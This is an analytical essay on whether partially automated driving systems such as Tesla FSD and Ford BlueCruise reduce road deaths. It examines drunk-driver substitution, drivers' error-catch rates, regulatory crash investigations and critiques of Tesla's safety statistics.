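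How much drunk driving the system replaces probably depends more on the time of day than on the road, because alcohol impairment among drivers in fatal crashes is three times as common at night as during the day. The Autopilot groups are defined by road, weather and traffic, not by time of day. If owners mainly use the system on their commute, hardly any of its miles will replace drunk driving. But traffic is often light late at night, so owners who prefer to use it on empty freeways might also use it to drive home after drinking.

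A system that also handles city streets, such as FSD Supervised, could cover the whole trip home from a bar. It might therefore replace more drunk driving than a highway-only system does, which could either reduce or increase deaths.

None of this gives the impaired share of the system's miles, which the break-even condition requires. Mueller and colleagues asked about sleeping at the wheel but not about driving drunk. The answers about sleep are also hard to trust. Among Autopilot users, 10% said they at least sometimes slept while driving with the system on, but 6% said the same about driving with it off, so some of them were probably answering carelessly.

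The available evidence suggests the share is below average, because the users are older than the typical drunk driver and prefer easy conditions. We can only guess whether it is below the threshold of about two thirds of the average. If it is, the hypothetical system increases road deaths.

### Drunk and drowsy drivers who do use it

Some drunk drivers use partial automation. Morris (2018), in *Tesla Driver, Passed Out Drunk, Tells Highway Patrol Autopilot Was in Charge*, describes a man California police found unconscious in his car with a very high blood alcohol level. Such cases become known because something went wrong or an officer noticed, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

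The best-documented case is one of two fatal BlueCruise crashes the NTSB linked to overreliance on the system. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was using BlueCruise hands-free on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, driving her Ford at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Ford hit a stationary car and pushed it into another, killing the drivers of those two cars. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) estimates her blood alcohol concentration at .14 to .19. She had also used cannabis and was probably looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged her with DUI homicide, and Newsday reported in 2026 that the case was still pending.

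Neither the driver nor the car braked. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because signs and bridges could trigger false alarms. Automatic emergency braking was still supposed to work at that speed, but it did not activate. Ford told investigators it would not expect such a system to recognize a stationary vehicle reliably at high speed in the dark. At 72 mph, avoiding the crash therefore depended almost entirely on a drunk driver. The car's camera, which Ford had designed to detect distraction but not impairment or drowsiness, recorded her as facing forward for the last five seconds.

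The NTSB blamed the driver's impairment and her distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on BlueCruise. It also criticized Ford for letting the system run so far above the speed limit. The investigation could not establish what she would have done without BlueCruise. She might have driven home drunk anyway and crashed, or she might have watched the road more closely.

The crash does show why it is unrealistic to assume a rate of 1.0 whoever is supervising. Suppose the system's rate is 1.0 with sober supervisors but 11 with drunk ones. It would still prevent two thirds of the deaths on drunk drivers' miles. But its average rate across all driving would be 1.10, the same as without it, so it would save no lives even if drunk drivers used it as much as sober ones. If they used it less, it would add deaths.

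Drowsy drivers raise the same question, and Tesla has encouraged some of them to use its system. In September 2025 owners began to see the message "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused" (MobileSyrup, *New Tesla notification suggests drowsy drivers use Full Self-Driving*, 2025). Tanya Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Tesla that such a function could encourage drowsy or otherwise impaired drivers to use the system, although Tesla's manuals require an attentive driver.

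Tesla's message makes some sense if the driver would keep driving anyway, because the system then replaces drowsy driving and might be safer even if poorly supervised. But the message could also persuade someone to keep going when they would otherwise have stopped to rest, and the remaining miles would then add risk.

### Trips that people would not otherwise have driven

A drunk person who would have taken a taxi may drive instead because the car seems able to handle the trip. That adds deaths even if the system makes drunk driving much safer, because the drunk driver replaces a sober taxi driver with a rate of about 0.78.

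If people who have been drinking use the system instead of taking a taxi, the harm depends on how safe the system is with a drunk driver. At a rate of 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles, the system prevents 32 deaths for every 100 million miles of drunk driving it replaces, and adds only 0.22 for every 100 million miles of taxi rides it replaces. It would take more than 140 replaced taxi rides to cancel out the benefit of replacing one drunk drive of the same length. At a rate of 11, the system prevents 22 deaths and adds about 10 over the same distances, so roughly two taxi rides are enough. Manufacturers could easily cause that much switching by suggesting that their cars can keep a drunk driver safe.

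Some trips of this kind are justified. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes a man who used FSD to travel 13 miles to a hospital during a heart attack, and credits the system with saving his life. Using FSD probably also protected other people on the road if he would otherwise have driven himself, but it may have put them at more risk if he would have called an ambulance.

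Sober people may also drive more when driving is less tiring. With the hypothetical system, a sober driver's extra mile does as much harm as 4.5 replaced miles, because the full rate of 1.0 counts, not just the difference of 0.22. Even a system 9% safer than a sober driver would save no lives if it led people to drive 10% more.

Several studies have found that owners of these cars do drive more:

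- Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin linked features such as adaptive cruise control and backup cameras to about 1,200 extra miles a year, or 10%, according to SSTI's *Partially automated vehicles increase VMT* (2022). With automatic braking as well, the increase was about 2,300 miles.
- A California study, *A Quantitative Investigation into the Impact of Partially Automated Vehicles*, put the effect of Autopilot at 4,884 miles a year.
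- In the 2019 study of Autopilot owners, the two groups that used it most drove close to 15,000 miles a year, compared with about 10,000 for the others.

It is hard to tell whether the technology causes people to drive more. UC Davis' *How Partially Automated Vehicles Could Lead to More Driving* points out that Tesla buyers may already have driven more, or that people who drive a lot may become more comfortable with Autopilot. To address this, the California estimate matches Autopilot users with similar people who don't use it, but matching can't remove differences that the survey didn't measure, such as a new job far from home.

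The Texas researchers also controlled for people's tendency to buy these features and to drive more, but their estimates are probably still too high. Automatic braking does nothing on an ordinary trip, so it is hard to see why it would lead people to drive another 1,100 miles a year. More likely, people who expect to drive a lot buy better-equipped cars. Some increase in driving is still plausible, especially on long trips.

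### Whether drivers take more risks

Drivers who feel protected may also behave less carefully, which researchers call risk compensation. In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, 49% of Super Cruise users said they at least sometimes texted while driving with the system on, compared with 14% with it off. The figures were 44% and 18% for Autopilot, and 19% and 10% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

These answers could mean that the system leads people to text, or that people who are determined to text switch it on first. In the second case, it replaces distracted driving, which is more dangerous than the sober average, so the system compares more favorably. Probably both happen. But 45% of Super Cruise users said they could text more often with the system on, which is hard to explain if they were only moving the same texting to safer moments.

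There is some evidence on the other side. In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving*, people who drove partially automated cars on real roads tended to disagree that the systems let them do more things unrelated to driving. They also held back from using the systems on hilly or winding roads and in heavy traffic. But they knew researchers were studying them, and may have been more careful than an owner driving alone.

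This kind of restraint reduces how many errors the system can make. But it does little to get the system used in place of the dangerous driving that most needs replacing, since a drunk driver on an empty road may see no reason to hold back or to switch the system on.

### Aiming the technology at dangerous drivers

If the benefit comes from a small group of drivers, it seems sensible to aim the technology at them. Giving it to people with drunk-driving convictions would reach very few of them. Only 2% of drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 had such a conviction from the previous five years, according to *State of Drunk Driving Fatalities in America*, a summary of federal data by a distiller-funded group.

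Cars could instead detect impairment as it happens. Many already have a camera pointed at the driver, though Tesla's *Driver Drowsiness Warning* uses it only to warn. If a car detects a drunk driver and merely refuses to switch on partial automation, the person may drive home without it, at a rate of 33 instead of 1.0 or 11. A lockout that makes sense for a distracted sober driver could therefore make a drunk driver more dangerous.

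The NTSB recommends that all new vehicles be able to prevent or limit driving when they detect alcohol impairment. This technology would save slightly more lives per mile of drunk driving than the hypothetical system, because it would prevent all 33 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 32. It would also remove most of the case for the system, because without drunk driving the average rate would fall to the sober rate of 0.78, and a system with a rate of 1.0 would add deaths.

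Congress required a rule on such technology by November 2024 in a law it passed in 2021. NHTSA asked for comments in January 2024 and received more than 18,000. When the NTSB published its report in March 2026, NHTSA expected to finish analyzing the comments by that November but had no date for a rule.

False alarms are a serious obstacle, because Americans would not tolerate for long a detector that stops about as many sober drivers as drunk ones. That would happen if one trip in 100 had a drunk driver and the detector caught all of them but also flagged 1% of sober drivers.

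A less sensitive detector could still prevent many deaths, because the most dangerous drivers are very drunk. In 2024, 68% of alcohol-impaired-driving deaths occurred in crashes where at least one driver had a blood alcohol concentration of .15 or higher, nearly twice the usual legal limit. A detector set at that level should wrongly flag fewer sober people, and would still cover crashes that killed about 8,100 people that year, though alcohol will not have caused all of those crashes.

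Automation could also help when a driver becomes incapable during a trip. Stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous, as the Philadelphia crash showed, so the car should first steer itself to a safe place. Partial automation isn't designed to drive without a competent supervisor, but here it would have to do so for only about a minute. Sober drivers could still do all their ordinary driving themselves.

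## Whether a supervising driver catches the system's errors

The hypothetical system's fatality rate of 1.0 is for the software and its supervising driver together. The pair can be safer than either alone, because the driver can correct the software's errors and the software keeps the car in its lane when the driver looks away. But the pair can be more dangerous than the driver alone if the driver fails to correct software errors that they would not have made themselves.

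### A model of the catch rate

Call an error potentially fatal if it would kill someone unless the driver corrected it in time. The catch rate, c, is the share of these errors that the driver does correct. If the software makes e of them per 100 million miles, and each one that gets through kills one person, the combined fatality rate is

s = e × (1 − c)

The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has published a reliable measurement of e or c for a car on sale.

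| Potentially fatal errors per 100 million miles | Catch rate | Combined fatality rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 97% | 0.6 |
| 20 | 95% | 1.0 |
| 20 | 90% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.0 |

With 20 errors, a supervising driver has to catch about 96% of them to match the sober-driving rate of 0.78. A driver who catches 97% brings the rate down to 0.6, while one who catches 95% brings it down only to 1.0. Two thirds more people die with the second driver, who misses 5% of the errors instead of 3%.

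Now suppose the manufacturer halves the errors from 20 to 10. If drivers still catch 95%, deaths also halve. But if they trust the better software more and catch only 90%, the death rate stays at 1.0.

Without supervision, software with 20 potentially fatal errors would be about 18 times as deadly as the average driver. Nearly all the safety in this example therefore comes from the supervising driver, so it matters a great deal who that is. The rate of 11 assumed earlier for drunk supervisors implies that they catch 45% of the errors.

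### Why attention falls as the software improves

If a system makes 20 potentially fatal errors per 100 million miles, or one every 5 million, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter one about every 400 years. Most owners would never see such an error, and those who did would have had no practice catching one. They would see plenty of smaller mistakes, which might keep them alert, but those also become rarer as the software improves.

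The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with having people supervise machines in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask a person to check that the machine does it properly. The person gets out of practice, but has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when skill matters most. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training, but car owners usually get only a manual and some on-screen warnings.

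She also relied on wartime research into vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional jump that was twice as long as usual. They missed about 16% of these long jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

People are worse at detecting rare targets even when they haven't spent two hours on a boring task. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. This supports the model's assumption that better software can lower the catch rate by making errors rarer, although driving is a different task and a car heading for a truck is easier to notice than a tool in a cluttered image.

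Even a driver who notices the problem needs time to act. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), a review of 129 studies, found that people took 2.7 seconds on average to take over. A car at 70 mph travels about 280 feet in that time. In most of these experiments, drivers took over in response to an alarm. Partial automation often gives no alarm when it makes a mistake, because the software cannot warn the driver about a truck it has not detected.

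### What experiments show

Engineers call an error without a warning a silent failure. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues gave 24 drivers eight automated trips each along a rural road in a simulator. On every trip, the automation had a silent failure while overtaking. It steered toward a motorcyclist and would have hit them unless the driver intervened. The speed was fixed at 50 km/h and the pedals did not work, so the drivers could only steer.

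Half of the trips used shared control, in which the driver and the automation both steer continuously. On the other half, the automation steered until the driver applied enough force to take over. Drivers felt less understood by the car when their steering conflicted more with the automation's. Some complained that the car resisted them, but felt more in control when it gently guided them in the direction they already wanted to go.

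The experiment gives evidence of how people correct an error, but not of how often they would catch one on the road. The researchers had told the drivers that the automation might cause collisions, and its errors created a risk of collision every 1.4 kilometers, not every 5 million miles. All the drivers were between 23 and 36 years old, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary.

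A test-track experiment comes closer to measuring a catch rate. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports that 76 people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for half an hour and then failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane. Twenty-one of them crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle, and some had expected the car to avoid it. That is a catch rate of 72%, which would give a fatality rate of 5.6 in the model. The catch rate on real roads is probably higher, since people on a test track may assume that nobody would let them come to harm.

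On public roads, researchers have mostly measured drivers' attention, because dangerous system errors are too rare to study easily. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks. Those with Volvo's lane centering system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning, according to *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). In a later IIHS study, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and received some 3,900 warnings to pay attention. They typically responded in about three seconds, usually by nudging the steering wheel. Over time they learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they may not have become better at supervising the system.

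The most encouraging study is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), also from MIT, which recorded 21 Teslas over about 112,000 miles of Autopilot use. Drivers switched the system off 18,928 times, including 8,682 times in situations the researchers called tricky, and they seemed to remain vigilant enough to do so safely. This is good evidence that owners routinely correct ordinary mistakes. But the researchers found these situations by looking for driver takeovers, so they could not calculate how many dangerous errors drivers missed. Drivers in those years also had to correct Autopilot every few miles, which gave them plenty of practice.

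*Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (Xiang, Zhang and Yan, 2025) reports the more alarming finding that two thirds of drivers failed to recognize a risky situation before the car did something abnormal, such as weaving or braking sharply. The researchers collected 277 clips that drivers had posted online, but the clips rarely showed how the drivers reacted, so they asked more than 400 other people to watch the clips and respond. The finding deserves little weight because these viewers were neither driving nor in danger.

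### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation

Failed supervision can lead to fatal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot had been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

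| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
| --- | --- |
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react, about twice the average takeover time. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with braking data, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. The drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks, which at the time relied heavily on force applied to the steering wheel.

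Crash files can't be used to calculate the share of system errors that drivers catch, because they leave out every error that a driver corrected. A driver who catches 99.9% of errors and one who catches 90% could look equally inattentive in these files. The files do show that many of the misses were avoidable, so a more attentive driver would have caught more errors with the same software.

Drivers can miss an error even when they know the system makes it. In 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver, who had previously told his family that Autopilot steered toward the same spot. The NTSB concluded that he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone.

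NHTSA found that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined weak driver monitoring with software that people could use almost anywhere. Autopilot also resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering and switched off its own steering if they persisted, whereas rival systems let the driver steer and then resumed. Tesla's design could discourage people from taking part in the driving, and drivers in George and colleagues' simulator made a similar complaint.

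Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot in December 2023 and sent owners a software update with more warnings and controls. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 because of the recall, but also opened a query into whether the update was adequate. Updated cars had already been in at least 20 crashes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). When the agency's testers obscured the camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

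Twenty crashes prove little without the number of miles driven, since even a very good update would not prevent every crash. The test result is more worrying. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars by the end of 2025, but that figure does not measure how attentive their drivers are.

### Errors that leave the driver little time

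NHTSA's investigations of FSD concern a different problem, that even an attentive driver may be unable to correct some errors. In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation into traffic violations, covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Most of the incidents involved cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes.

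At least some of the cars seem to have stopped properly at a red light and then driven into the intersection while the light was still red, which a driver has little reason to expect. Others reportedly changed into an opposing lane with little notice. NHTSA is therefore examining whether the software's sudden maneuvers "forestall the driver's supervision". It asked Tesla for more data that December in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Many of the reports are unverified complaints, and 58 is a small number for so many cars, but sudden maneuvers could plausibly leave a driver no time to react. If a fifth of potentially fatal errors happened too fast for anyone to correct, drivers could catch at most 80% of them, however closely they watched.

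Another investigation concerns fog, dust and sun glare. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and FSD now relies only on cameras. The software is supposed to detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes, the software either missed the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA has identified nine such incidents, one of them fatal. Tesla has since developed an update, but by its own analysis the update might have helped in only three of the nine.

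The agency moved this investigation, then covering 3.2 million cars, to a more advanced stage in March 2026 and was still pursuing it in July. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) says that the drivers may not have known that the software was impaired or that they had to intervene. It also asks Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

Supervision is especially unreliable in poor visibility, which affects the driver as well as the cameras. Glare, for example, may blind both. A driver who catches 97% of the system's errors in clear weather could catch far fewer at sunset, when the system also makes more of them. An average catch rate measured mostly in good conditions would therefore overstate how many errors drivers catch at sunset.

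### The crash in Katy

In the model, the software makes an error and the driver either catches it or doesn't. Some deaths fit that description poorly, as a crash in Katy, Texas, shows.

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through the end of a residential street where traffic has to turn right, hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that he had been using Tesla's driving technology, and the police report said that he wasn't drunk, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). Tesla said that the driver had overridden the system.

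Data from the car partly supported both accounts. The driver had engaged FSD Supervised, but he pressed the accelerator all the way down before the crash (NTSB, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*, 2026). The car was traveling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Shepardson (2026) notes in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* that these preliminary findings support Tesla's argument that the driver caused the crash.

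They don't show why he pressed the pedal. He may have done so deliberately or meant to brake. If he meant to brake, he might have made the same mistake in any car, or he might have made it because he had not been using the pedals and suddenly had to take over. In the second case, the system contributed to the death even if its software worked correctly. The NTSB has not determined the cause. Its final report is due 12 to 24 months after it opened the case, according to TTNews.

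Legal proceedings have begun ahead of that report. Police arrested the driver for manslaughter on 1 July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The woman's family has sued both him and Tesla, which they consider at least partly responsible, according to ABC13 Houston's *Crash victim's family files lawsuit against Tesla, driver* (2026). A driver's use of the accelerator doesn't necessarily clear the manufacturer of liability. In an Autopilot case decided in August 2025, the driver had also overridden the system with the pedal, and the jury still assigned Tesla a third of the blame.

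Whoever was to blame, the death should count against the system only if the woman would have survived had the same man driven the same car without partial automation. No data recorder can show whether she would have. An analyst who counts every crash with FSD engaged would attribute the death to the system, while one who excludes crashes in which the driver overrode the system would attribute it to the driver. Either rule could be wrong in this case.

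Such cases are not rare enough to ignore. In NHTSA's Autopilot review, 111 of the 956 crashes happened after the driver appeared to have switched off the steering by accident while the cruise control kept going. Investigators studied 55 of these closely, and 43 occurred less than five seconds after the override. The model therefore needs another term for deaths that result from confusion between driver and machine:

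s = e × (1 − c) + u

If u is 0.2, a system with 20 errors and a 97% catch rate has a fatality rate of 0.8 instead of 0.6, and is no longer safer than a sober driver.

Fatal crashes are especially hard to classify. NHTSA set aside 15 of the 29 in the Autopilot review. It judged another vehicle to be at fault in four and had too little information about four more. In the other seven, Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash.

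### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee, rather than an owner, supervised the car from the passenger seat. The employee was paid to pay attention and could stop the car, so the early record doesn't measure the software's errors separately from the effect of supervision.

Electrek, a news site about electric cars, counted 14 robotaxi crashes that Tesla had reported to NHTSA by mid-January 2026. It estimated that the robotaxis had driven about 800,000 miles by then, which works out to about one crash every 57,000 miles.

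Whether this is a bad record depends on which human crashes it is compared with. The robotaxis crashed slightly less often than the human drivers in the naturalistic data, who had 20.2 crashes per million miles, including minor ones. The robotaxis' rate is almost nine times the human rate of about two police-reported crashes per million miles, but operators have to report many minor collisions that ordinary drivers would never mention to the police, including some in which another car bumps into a stationary robotaxi.

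Neither comparison is fair, because the naturalistic studies include some collisions too minor for a robotaxi operator to have to report, and they cover many kinds of road, whereas the robotaxis drove in one city. Tesla also withheld its descriptions of these crashes as confidential, so outsiders could not tell which ones its software had caused.

The robotaxis' record is evidence that the software had not become nearly free of errors, but it is too short to show much about deaths. At the average US rate, 800,000 miles of driving would produce about 0.01 deaths. The robotaxis also operated in a limited area that Tesla had chosen, so they may have made errors less often than FSD Supervised does on an unfamiliar road in another state.

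Better evidence may come from the Cybercab, a Tesla without a steering wheel or pedals, so nobody on board can drive it. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) reports that Tesla began carrying customers in a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026, and that there are about 1,000 in total. If all of them were in service and each drove 50,000 miles a year, there would be one death about every two years at a human fatality rate. Injuries and serious crashes will therefore be informative long before deaths are.

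### The case for a second pair of eyes

Supporters of partial automation can accept all of this and still argue that a fallible driver is safer with fallible software than alone. When a person driving an ordinary car looks down at a phone, the car may drift out of its lane. Partial automation usually keeps the car in its lane, and someone dies only if the software makes a serious error while the driver isn't watching. If the driver and the software each fail rarely and for unrelated reasons, they will very rarely fail at the same time.

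Suppose that drivers catch 99% of errors when attentive and 50% when inattentive. If they are inattentive 10% of the time, they miss 5.9% of errors overall. With 20 errors per 100 million miles, the fatality rate is 1.18, slightly higher than the average driver's. If they are inattentive only 5% of the time, the rate falls to 0.69, below a sober driver's.

So a modest improvement in attention could change the answer, and better driver monitoring might achieve it without any change to the driving software. IIHS first rated manufacturers' safeguards in March 2024 and found 11 of 14 systems poor, including Ford's BlueCruise and both of Tesla's. Two were marginal, and only Lexus's Teammate was acceptable. The institute checked whether each car monitored the driver's gaze and hands, how quickly its warnings escalated, and whether it slowed down if the driver didn't respond. The ratings assess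 design, so they don't show that Lexus drivers catch more errors. Several manufacturers, including Tesla, have changed their monitoring since then.

Camera monitoring can detect where drivers are looking but not what they are thinking. The drunk driver in the Philadelphia crash was facing forward, and the people who crashed on the test track were looking at the obstacle. Warnings can get drivers to look back at the road more easily than they can get them to expect a failure.

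A car could do more by keeping the driver physically involved. With shared control, drivers keep steering while the software helps, so they don't have to switch from watching to driving in an emergency. But they would lose much of the comfort that makes partial automation attractive. Strict monitoring also takes away much of that comfort, and it may annoy some owners so much that they stop using the system. If those owners are sober and the system's rate is 1.0, lives would also be saved when they drive themselves.

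## What Tesla's crash figures show

Nobody has reliably measured how many of a system's errors drivers catch, but crashes per mile reflect how well the software and the driver perform together. Tesla publishes more data of this kind than any other carmaker. By early 2026 its customers had driven more than 8.2 billion miles with FSD Supervised, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. At the average US fatality rate, that much driving would produce about 90 deaths, so a count of deaths would help greatly to show whether the system saves lives, but Tesla does not publish one. Its main measure is the "major collision", in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys.

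IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) reported Tesla's US figures for its own cars in July, and Internet Info Agency (2026) reported its estimate for the average US driver in June:

| Driving | Miles per major collision |
| --- | --- |
| FSD Supervised | 5.5 million |
| Manual Teslas with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| US average, as estimated by Tesla | 0.66 million |

FSD Supervised appears about eight times as safe as the average US driver, but only 2.5 times as safe as a person driving a Tesla with crash avoidance technology, which Tesla calls "active safety features." *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the company now claims a ninefold advantage over human drivers.

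### The case for the figures

Tesla's cars record collisions automatically, including many that the police never hear about. NHTSA estimates that drivers fail to report 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Tesla also counts collisions regardless of who was at fault. Koopman praises this practice in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, an otherwise scathing review.

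When Tesla compares its cars with each other, both groups also have the same recorders, and Tesla defines a crash the same way for both. Tesla calls this "the most direct and statistically valid comparison setup", which implies that the 2.5-fold difference is better evidence than the eightfold one. Its executives have preferred to cite larger numbers. In July 2025 its chief financial officer said that a car on FSD was ten times safer, and the chair of its board repeated the claim that November.

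The system also seems to be improving. On main urban streets, its rate of major collisions fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the rate for Teslas driven manually hardly changed.

### The comparison with the average American vehicle

To estimate the US average, Tesla divides all the miles that Americans drive by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Tesla therefore compares its own severe crashes with a much broader set of other people's crashes, which makes its cars look safer.

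Tesla claimed that its cars went ten times as far between crashes when using FSD or Autopilot. In May 2026 Reuters published a reanalysis by Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, that used only crashes with airbag deployments, which the same federal data also record. On this like-for-like measure, the cars went about three times as far. Benedetti warned that even this did not mean FSD was three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws.

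The same correction would reduce the current advantage from eightfold to about 2.5-fold, the same as the advantage over manual Teslas. If so, manual Teslas have airbag crashes about as often as the average US vehicle. That is surprising because the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars usually have better crash avoidance technology, though they may also have more airbags to deploy. Koopman notes that Tesla's insurance losses are unremarkable too.

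The difference in age should make Tesla look safer in any comparison with the whole US fleet, an objection ten researchers made to Reuters. Some of the US figures also depend on Tesla's own data. Federal data don't divide crashes by type of road in the way Tesla does, so the company took the split between highways and other roads from its own manually driven cars and applied it to the US average. It estimated the average US rate of minor collisions in the same way.

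One bias makes Tesla look worse than it should. The federal tow-away data come from police reports, so they miss unreported crashes, while Tesla's recorders don't depend on reports. But people are more likely to report a crash that needs a tow truck, and the omission is probably much smaller than the threefold error.

Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters said it amounted to misleading marketing rather than serious research. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

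Tesla also used the comparison to claim that FSD could save 32,000 lives a year, equivalent to 87% of all US road deaths in 2025. That would require every vehicle, including trucks and motorcycles, to be replaced by a Tesla using FSD, and deaths to fall as steeply as Tesla says major collisions do. Tesla included the claim in a presentation to Swedish regulators, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*. RDW, the Dutch authority that approved the system, says it does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics.

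### The comparison with manual Teslas

On 1 September 2026 Tesla published a dashboard of evidence that it had used to seek European approval. Tesla's *Article 39* contains crash counts for North America from January to October 2025. Tesla says it checked these counts with RDW over several months. FSD Supervised covered 1.9 billion miles and had 382 major collisions. Teslas driven manually with active safety features covered 25 billion miles and had 12,668.

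Highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and they made up 63% of the FSD miles but only 46% of the manual ones. This makes FSD look better than it is. The dashboard corrects for the problem by comparing the two groups separately on each type of road:

| Type of road | Major collisions with FSD | Difference from manual Teslas | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highways | 142 | −45% | −34% to −54% |
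| Arterial roads | 29 | −69% | −55% to −78% |
| Main urban streets | 162 | −50% | −41% to −57% |
| Local streets | 49 | −40% | −21% to −55% |

If manual Teslas had driven the same miles as FSD on each type of road, and crashed at their usual rate for that type, they would have had about 753 major collisions, compared with 382 for FSD. Adjusting for road type in this way reduces FSD's advantage from 2.5-fold to twofold, or 49% fewer major collisions, with a confidence interval of roughly 44% to 54%.

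Tesla's statistical method is conventional. It uses Poisson regression, which assumes that crashes occur independently at a steady rate. Tesla switched to a negative binomial model, which gives wider uncertainty intervals, where daily counts varied much more than that assumption allows, as they did for manual highway driving. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference in crash rates.

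But a confidence interval accounts only for chance. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and says the results are not causal estimates. A driver who takes over in heavy rain moves the most dangerous part of the trip from the FSD group to the manual group. Koopman makes the same point about sun glare, which can force FSD to hand over.

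The drivers differ as well. FSD accounted for only about 7% of Tesla miles, and Koopman suggests that the people who pay for it may be older or live in areas with better roads. The cars also differ, because the dashboard counts FSD only in cars with Tesla's newest computer, Hardware 4, while the manual group appears to cover nearly all Teslas with active safety features. Newer cars or more careful owners could account for part of FSD's advantage.

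For these differences to explain the whole gap, FSD miles would have to be about half as risky as manual miles on the same type of road. That would be a large effect, but others nearly as large are common in this field. In Tesla's own figures, people driving manually in Europe have 38% to 45% fewer major collisions than those driving manually in North America, in the same make of car and on the same four types of road. In Cicchino's study of Nissans, cars with partial automation had 43% fewer rear-end crashes even on slow roads, where drivers rarely used the automation.

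In the dashboard's study of lane changes in late 2025, Tesla removed some of the difference between drivers by limiting both the FSD and manual-driving groups to Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. On highways, FSD had eight minor collisions in 163 million lane changes, while drivers had 528 in 106 million, so the rate with FSD was 99% lower. Over all highway driving, FSD reduced minor collisions by only 52%. The 99% figure is probably inflated because drivers can choose to make the awkward lane changes themselves.

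Tesla also reports that its cameras detected signs of fatigue a third as often on highways when FSD was on, and argues that the system keeps drivers fresher. It may, but people may also use FSD at times of day when they are less tired. If so, the fatigue data are evidence of the bias that Tesla could not remove from the crash comparison.

The dashboard also compares FSD with Teslas too old to have active safety features, and FSD had 71% to 90% fewer major collisions than those cars. The older Teslas are a poor substitute for the average US vehicle, although Tesla considers them the most representative of the average vehicle on the road. They had a major collision about every 850,000 miles, whereas Benedetti's correction implies roughly one every 2 million miles for the average US vehicle.

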